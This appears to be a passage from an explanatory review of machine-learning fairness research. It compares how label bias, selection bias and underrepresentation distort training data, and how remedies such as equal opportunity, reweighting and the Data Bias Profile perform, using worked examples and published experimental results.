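| Correction | Omission of successful people | Mislabelling of successful people | Both, with unsuccessful people also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works under the conditions | Works under the conditions | Works under the conditions |
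| Equalised odds | Works under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Extra weight for the disadvantaged group's favourable labels | Works | Works | Can fail |

In the company's example, equalised odds fails after mislabelling. The best rule accepts 10 of the 50 younger applicants recorded as unqualified but 30 of the 75 older ones, because 20 of those 30 are qualified and were mislabelled. After omission, the best rule accepts 10 of the 50 applicants recorded as unqualified in each group.

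Unlike reweighing, the weights in the last row change only the disadvantaged group's favourable rows. For the omission records, a weight of 2 brings the older applicants' success rate back to 1/2, which reweighing did not do. The developer can infer this weight from the younger applicants' rate only by assuming that the younger applicants' records are right and that the groups have equal true rates. For the mislabelled records, the corresponding weight of 3 gives older applicants a 67% chance with a high score and 25% with a low one, so the decisions are right but the probabilities are wrong. This explains how Blum and Stangl can say that weights correct mislabelling while Favier and colleagues say that they don't.

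When both distortions occur, they can hide each other. Suppose that 30 of 120 people in the disadvantaged group are qualified, the records omit 60 of the 90 unqualified people, and a manager mislabels 15 of the qualified ones. The records then show 15 successes among 60 people, which matches the true rate of one quarter, so a developer who compares rates sees nothing to correct. But half of the qualified people still have the wrong label, so if the features identify the qualified people perfectly, rejecting the whole group looks as accurate in these records as accepting only the qualified people.

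Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity altogether. In their counterexample, missing records leave a perfect rule accepting one third of the disadvantaged group's records and half of the other group's. They write that parity has similar limitations after mislabelling, but this is not true for the company's records. The best rule still accepts 50 people in each group, and it makes the fewest recorded errors of any rule with equal acceptance rates. This agrees with Favier and colleagues' theorem that label bias leaves the features, and therefore the fair model's gap, unchanged.

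Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain the success of equal opportunity more generally. They write p for a person's true chance of success and show that omission, flipped labels and their combination all change it to

(Pp + Q) / (Rp + S),

where P, Q, R and S are constants for each group. Within a group, this change keeps everyone in the same order. The right rule is therefore still available as a separate cut-off for each group, and the fairness constraint only has to find the cut-offs. They prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extend the recovery result to cases where the best rule is more reliable for some people than for others.

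### Correcting label bias with weights alone

Jiang and Nachum instead assume that the labeller tries to be accurate but is prejudiced, perhaps unconsciously. In their model, the biased labels are as close as possible to the true ones for a given amount of bias. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For demographic parity with one protected group, this implies that prejudice multiplies the group's odds of a favourable label by a constant, so weighting the training examples can reverse it. They prove that training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with a slightly different distribution of features.

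Their algorithm finds the weights by trial:

1. Train a model and measure how far it is from parity.
2. If the group receives too few favourable predictions, raise the weight of its favourable examples and lower the weight of its unfavourable ones.
3. Train again, and repeat.

Methods that leave recorded labels unchanged have an advantage over relabelling, which Jiang and Nachum say the law may treat as training on falsified data.

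Favier and colleagues define selection bias as a constant change in odds and label bias as a linear change in probabilities, so the two papers use "label bias" for different distortions. If the algorithm reaches exact parity on the invented company's mislabelled records, it gives older applicants a 71% chance with a high score and 29% with a low one, instead of the true 80% and 20%. With the omission records, weights of this form could restore the true chances exactly, but the algorithm would go past them to about 85% and 27%, because it stops only when it reaches parity on the distorted records.

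Jiang and Nachum also tested their method on pictures of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training pictures to "2". An ordinary model classified 88.2% of the test pictures correctly, their method 96.2%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.9%. However, the researchers set a target for their method that 2s make up 10% of its predictions, which is the rate in the true labels. An employer with biased ratings usually doesn't know the true rate.

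### Assumptions behind the theorems

All these results except Jiang and Nachum's depend on the bias being unrelated to the features within each group. Suppose instead that the invented company's manager feels threatened by able older applicants and rejects 32 of the 40 qualified ones with high scores, but none of the 10 qualified ones with low scores. The recorded success rate is then 16% for high scores and 20% for low ones. Low scorers now rank above high scorers, so no separate cut-off for older applicants can select the high scorers without also selecting the low scorers.

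In *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, Favier and Calders prove that several common assumptions in fairness research imply that bias never changes the order of people within a group. Their counterexample is a program that prefers men. If it reads two men's CVs, one written in the first person and the other in the third, it may rank the second man higher because "he" reveals his sex more clearly than "I" does. A fair correction would then have to raise the first man relative to the second, which methods that only adjust groups against each other can't do.

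Many of the theorems also require a label with only two values, so they don't apply directly to amounts such as medical costs.

Even if every assumption holds, several distortions can fit the same data. If an analyst knows that the company's mislabelled records come from label bias in a world with statistical parity, the formula still gives a range of 37.5% to 62.5% for the true success rate. The lower figure would be right if the manager had also passed a fifth of the unqualified younger applicants.

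The omission records also fit more than one type of bias. The company could have omitted 25 qualified older applicants and labelled everyone else correctly, or it could have omitted nobody but wrongly passed 8% of unqualified younger applicants and wrongly rejected 15% of qualified older ones. In both cases, people with the same score have the same true chance of being qualified, whatever their age. As with the companies that had unfair raters or missing women, telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as how many older people applied.

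## What experiments show about types, detection and remedies

Researchers can rarely tell from real records which bias produced them, but in an experiment they can add a known bias and measure its effect. Marina Ceccon and colleagues (2025) did this with seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* to find out which types do the most harm. Other researchers have tested which fairness criteria and remedies still work when a particular bias is present.

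### Fewer rows and wrong labels

Five of the seven datasets are tables. Adult shows whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000, and Compas shows whether defendants reoffended within two years. Crime covers violent crime in American communities, Folktables covers employment, and German covers credit risk. The other two contain medical images. NIH has chest X-rays, and Fitzpatrick17k has photographs of skin conditions. In these, the presence of disease counts as the favourable label, because a missed diagnosis can leave a patient untreated.

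Ceccon and colleagues altered the data for training and validation but not the test data. They created underrepresentation by removing some of the disadvantaged group's rows, and label bias by changing some of its favourable labels to unfavourable. They repeated each experiment ten times. With a for the advantaged group and d for the disadvantaged one, they measured the equal opportunity gap:

gap = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = d, Y = 1)

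The table gives the average gaps for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. The last column is explained below.

| Dataset and attribute | No added bias | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
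| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| NIH, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| German, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Compas, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

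Removing 80% of the women from Adult hardly changed the gap. Removing all of them lowered the share of high-earning women whom the model identified from 53% to about 40%, and so did mislabelling a fifth of the women with high incomes. In the X-ray data, flipping all the women's favourable labels produced a model that detected disease in 52% of the men who had it and 3% of the women who had it.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more. They warn against using this result to justify neglecting inclusion. Good data on disadvantaged groups are often scarce, so they recommend using such data to test models rather than train them.

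### The effect of proxies

To measure proxy strength, the researchers trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The four cases with scores above 0.9 also had the four largest gaps after all the labels were flipped.

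This comparison between datasets is not conclusive, because they differ in other ways. In Folktables, for instance, the disadvantaged group makes up only 11% of the data, so flipping its labels affects few rows. A second experiment gives better evidence. After the researchers removed the most revealing features from Adult and Folktables one by one, flipped labels had less effect on the gap. Jones and Glocker's earlier experiments with medical images suggested the same thing.

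A model can do serious harm even when the gap between groups is small. Flipping all the favourable labels for Black defendants in Compas reduced the gap slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the model predicted correctly fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. The false labels also affected predictions for white defendants because the model could not easily tell the groups apart. Another model, a support vector classifier, predicted that practically everyone would reoffend, and its gap was zero.

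None of the models received the protected attribute, so these results also bear on fairness through unawareness. Withholding the attribute did little to protect women in Adult, where other features revealed gender. In Compas, withholding it kept the gap small, but the model became useless for both groups.

### How much the underrepresentation results prove

There is no common scale for comparing the removal of 80% of a group with the flipping of 20% of its favourable labels. The comparison also depends on the fairness measure used. Flipping favourable labels to unfavourable ones teaches a model to miss favourable cases, which is the error that equal opportunity measures, whereas removing rows at random does not push the model towards either label.

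The groups also remained fairly large. The X-ray experiment used one image from each of 30,805 patients, so after the 80% cut, more than 2,000 women's scans remained for training. A model might perform much worse on a group with only 20 scans.

Underrepresentation did harm both image models on another measure, the gap between groups in balanced accuracy (the average of a model's success rates on favourable and unfavourable cases). Ceccon and colleagues found that after an 80% cut, the underrepresented group's disadvantage grew by about 0.02 in the X-ray data and 0.05 in the skin data, both statistically significant changes. Studies by Shankar and colleagues and by Buolamwini and Gebru found much larger failures in image recognition, but neither varied the training data to isolate the cause.

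Some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The original gap in German was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In the X-ray data, the gap was wider after a 20% cut (0.04) than after an 80% cut (0.03), so some of the change is probably noise.

This variation weakens the paper's most surprising claim, that leaving a group out may be better than including it with slightly biased labels. When a fifth of the favourable labels were false, leaving the group out narrowed the average gap in six of the eight cases, but the change was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status (0.13 against 0.06). Even there, label bias doesn't fully explain the change, because leaving out unmarried people also narrowed the gap when their labels were unaltered. A model trained only on married people, 45% of whom had high incomes, probably predicted high incomes more often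 for married and unmarried people alike.

The test data that Ceccon and colleagues call "unbiased" are random samples of the original datasets, so they keep any bias in the original labels. For example, software extracted the X-ray labels from doctors' reports and may have made more mistakes for one sex. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding bias to data that may already have been biased.

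### The Data Bias Profile

A developer with real data doesn't know which biases they contain. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, a summary of three measures that require no outside data. The first, for underrepresentation, is the representation difference:

RD = Pr(A = a) − Pr(A = d)

The second, for label bias, is the separation difference. Let AUC(g, h) be the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with a favourable label from group g than to a random person with an unfavourable label from group h. Then

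SD = ½ × {[AUC(a, d) − AUC(d, a)] + [AUC(a, a) − AUC(d, d)]}

A high value means that the model separates favourable from unfavourable labels less well when the disadvantaged group is involved. The third measure is the proxy strength from the earlier table. If s(x) is the second model's score for how likely a person with features x is to belong to the disadvantaged group, it is

sAUC = Pr(s(xᵢ) > s(xⱼ) | Aᵢ = d, Aⱼ = a)

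When the researchers injected the three biases separately, each measure rose with the type of bias it was meant to detect and stayed fairly flat for the other two. The one clear exception was in the Compas dataset, where the separation difference hardly responded to label bias.

The injected biases did not include outcome-dependent selection. The invented company from the previous section, with its 100 younger and 100 older applicants, shows why that matters. Suppose that a model's scores equal the recorded success rates, and count ties as half. For the records in which a manager mislabelled half of the qualified older applicants,

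SD = ½ × [(0.92 − 0.64) + (0.80 − 0.70)] = 0.19

| Records | Does the model distinguish the age groups? | RD | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the qualified older applicants mislabelled | Yes | 0 | 0.19 |
| Half of the qualified older applicants omitted | Yes | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Half of the qualified older applicants mislabelled | No | 0 | 0 |

The separation difference is nearly as high for the omission records, in which every label is correct. It would also be 0.19 if the mislabelled records were accurate and older applicants really were half as likely to be qualified. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from correct data about groups that differ.

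The last row also shows that the measure detects none of the false labels if the model can't tell the groups apart. This may be why the measure barely rose for Compas, although it did rise for Folktables, where proxies are about as weak.

The evidence that a profile can guide the choice of remedy comes from two datasets. Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, has strong proxies and a high separation difference, while Folktables is low on both. Ceccon and colleagues predicted that removing the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute would reduce unfairness only in Adult. As predicted, unfairness fell sharply there and barely changed in Folktables. But two contrasting examples can't show how well the profile works for datasets in between, and the researchers offer no thresholds for when a bias is excessive. They also suggest that a developer could respond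 to a high separation difference by repairing the labels, but they didn't test that remedy in this demonstration.

They hope that developers will use such profiles to document the examination for bias that Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires.

### Fairness criteria under label and feature errors

A developer who suspects a particular error can also choose a fairness criterion that the error doesn't distort. Liao and Naghizadeh studied a firm that sets a cut-off for each group using biased data and then applies the cut-offs to people whose features it measures correctly. They asked whether a criterion that the firm satisfied on the biased data would also hold in reality:

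| Error in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group have unfavourable labels | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group have favourable labels | Holds | Generally fails | Holds |
| Features make the disadvantaged group look less qualified | Generally fails | Holds if the error spares qualified people | Holds if the error spares unqualified people |

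A false positive is an unqualified person whom the firm accepts. Each criterion still holds if the labelling error does not affect the people it compares. At the invented company, the mislabelled older applicants were recorded as unqualified. Equal opportunity held because it compares only people recorded as qualified, but equalised odds failed because it also compares false positive rates among those recorded as unqualified.

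Errors that favour the advantaged group have the opposite effect. Suppose the company's manager wrongly passes a fifth of the unqualified younger applicants and judges everyone else correctly. The best rule, which accepts everyone with a high score, accepts 80% of the truly qualified people in each group, but according to the records it accepts 42 of the 60 qualified younger applicants (70%) and 40 of the 50 qualified older ones (80%). A developer who equalises these recorded rates will favour younger applicants in reality.

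Demographic parity doesn't depend on labels, so neither kind of label error affects it, but errors in features can. If the records understate older applicants' test scores by 10 points, the firm may need a lower cut-off for them to equalise acceptance rates. Once it measures their scores correctly, that cut-off accepts too many of them.

Decisions can get worse even when a fairness criterion is met. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that unfavourable label errors raise the cut-offs for both groups under all three criteria. The firm then rejects qualified people in the advantaged group too, and its profit falls under demographic parity and equal opportunity.

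One experiment tested the theory on FICO credit scores. It treated the recorded repayment rates of Black and white Americans as correct, then lowered the rates for Black people to simulate bias. Demographic parity and equal opportunity still held, but the gap in false positive rates grew from less than 0.01 to 0.04. Without any fairness criterion, even fairly low levels of bias led the lender to reject every Black applicant.

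Experiments with label errors in the Adult and German datasets mostly agreed with the theory. The exception was in German, where equal opportunity still held despite favourable label errors for people over 30. Few people in that group were unqualified, so there were few labels to change, and the model already accepted most qualified people of all ages. In a simulation of feature errors that affected only qualified people, equal false positive rates held but the other two criteria failed, as predicted.

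### Remedies on simulated biases

Favier and colleagues compared remedies on artificial data in which group and label were independent, so the fair data had statistical parity. They generated the features from the group and label, added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, and tested each model on the fair data. They ran every experiment ten times.

Their baseline was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method, trains a model against a second one that learns to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. It performed best against label bias, but under selection bias it harmed one of the groups, as one would expect from their theorem about demographic parity.

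Two other methods transform the data before training. One, which learns a new representation that hides group membership, showed a weaker version of the same pattern and predicted poorly under both biases. The other, the disparate impact remover, adjusts each feature separately to make the groups look alike. Increasing bias affected it the least. Favier and colleagues think this may be because they generated the features independently of one another, which suits a method that treats them separately. Real features, such as education and income, are usually related.

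The weak result for reweighing under selection bias may be due to the random forests, as Favier and colleagues suggested. Many random forests grow each tree until the rows at the end of a branch all have the same label, and weighting those rows can't change the label that the branch predicts. Repeating the experiment with logistic regression would help test this.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds that, in simulated data, reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the outcome is more common. It adds that the size and direction of such effects depend on the data, and that its results are not an argument against fairness interventions in general.

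Baumann and colleagues' lending simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* separate biases that Favier and colleagues group together. When the bank's repayment records were wrong for one group, the only remedies that worked were withholding the protected attribute and post-processing the predictions to achieve demographic parity. All the remedies had to use the faulty records because the true outcomes were hidden.

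Withholding the attribute also equalised acceptance rates when historical bias affected repayment directly, but not when it affected salaries, because the model could still use the salary differences. Unawareness may therefore be effective against label bias if the other features are poor predictors of group membership, whereas in Adult they predicted it too well.

Legast, Fouss and Calders added label and selection bias to real datasets that contained little discrimination. They compared three remedies, reweighing, relabelling and unawareness, and their results offer some guidance on when to use each. They also found that other characteristics of the dataset affected how well the remedies worked, so the type of bias alone was not enough to choose a remedy.

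In *ProbLog4Fairness*, the developer diagnoses the bias by writing an explicit model of how it arose, and the training method uses that model to correct for it. The experiments include a useful benchmark, a model trained on unbiased features and labels, which shows how much any correction could recover at best.

### A dataset with fair and biased labels

*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents a dataset that gives each person two labels, the one they deserve and one from decision-makers who were biased against men. Researchers can train a model on the biased labels and test it on the fair ones. In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), Lenders and Calders explain that they wanted an alternative to simulated data, which probably miss much of the complexity and noise of real decisions.

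*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes how the biased labels arose. Participants in a study predicted grades, and the researchers converted these predictions into yes-or-no labels. A developer who assumed that women were the disadvantaged group would correct the labels in the wrong direction and increase the bias.

Favier and colleagues cite this dataset as further evidence against a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The dataset concerns biased labels, however, so it can't show whether a remedy would also work against selection bias. The fair labels also depend on a judgement about what people deserve.

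Lenders argues that developers should find out where in the data a system discriminates instead of relying on a single fairness score. Her thesis includes a model that withholds predictions that appear discriminatory and refers those cases to a human expert with an explanation. This could help when prejudice affects only some members of a group, such as the able older applicants who made the company's manager feel threatened. But the expert needs better information or judgement than the people who produced the labels.

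### Evidence on practice

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) classified 95 studies in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* and found less emphasis on the root causes of bias than on methods and algorithms. Only 6 studies dealt with defining the problem, the stage at which a developer chooses what the label should represent, while 31 dealt with developing the model. Reweighing was the most frequently mentioned approach, appearing in 13 studies.

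Nepomuceno and Petrillo also report that 45 studies focused on post-processing, 33 on pre-processing and 30 on in-processing, with some studies in more than one category. They counted any work on a model after training as post-processing, so the 45 include studies that test for unfairness without correcting it. Their search covered one database and required the word "software", which would have excluded many machine-learning papers.

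They found limited collaboration with industry and judged most proposed solutions far from ready for industrial use. But their figures cover published research, so they can't show how developers choose remedies at work. In one documented case, that of the health-cost algorithm, the manufacturer matched the remedy to the diagnosis by testing a new label.
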